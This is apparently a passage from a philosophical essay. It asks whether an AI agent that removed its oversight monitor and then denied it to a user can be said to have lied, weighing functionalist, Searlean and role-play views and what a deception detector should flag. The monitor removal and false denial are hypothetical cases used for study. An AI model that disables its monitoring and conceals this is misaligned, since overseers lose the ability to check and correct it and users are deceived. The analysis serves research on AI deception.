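People who ask whether the agent *meant* what it said may be asking whether it still had accurate information about the removal, and whether it denied the removal because of what the user would then believe. If so, the answer helps us predict what the agent will do. Cooney and colleagues similarly argue that a single dangerous action may be a mistake that will not recur, but that evidence the model also had a harmful goal gives us more reason to expect another attempt. A functional role theorist or an interpretationist can say that an agent with the right pattern of states or behavior meant to mislead. On either view, "it lied" is a short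 way of stating many of the concealment hypothesis's predictions.

Suppose we know how the agent responds to every change in the table, and in enough other situations to predict its reports well. Searle would say that it still did not mean its denial, because it only manipulated symbols. A selection theorist might say that training never gave any of its states the function of tracking what it had done. Someone who thinks reference requires an intention might say that its word "monitor" did not refer to the monitor. Reversing any of these verdicts would not change our predictions of the agent's reports.

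Researchers can disagree about whether a detector was right to flag a role-playing agent and still give the operator the same advice. Suppose tests show that the agent was writing as a careful engineer when it denied removing the monitor, and that it tells the truth when a user asks it to drop the role. By von Klinski's definition, it lied if the default assistant, asked plainly, would consistently have admitted removing the monitor. Someone who thinks the role changed the agent's beliefs will say that the denial was sincere. They will disagree about whether the detector should have flagged the denial, but both should advise the operator to ask again without the role.
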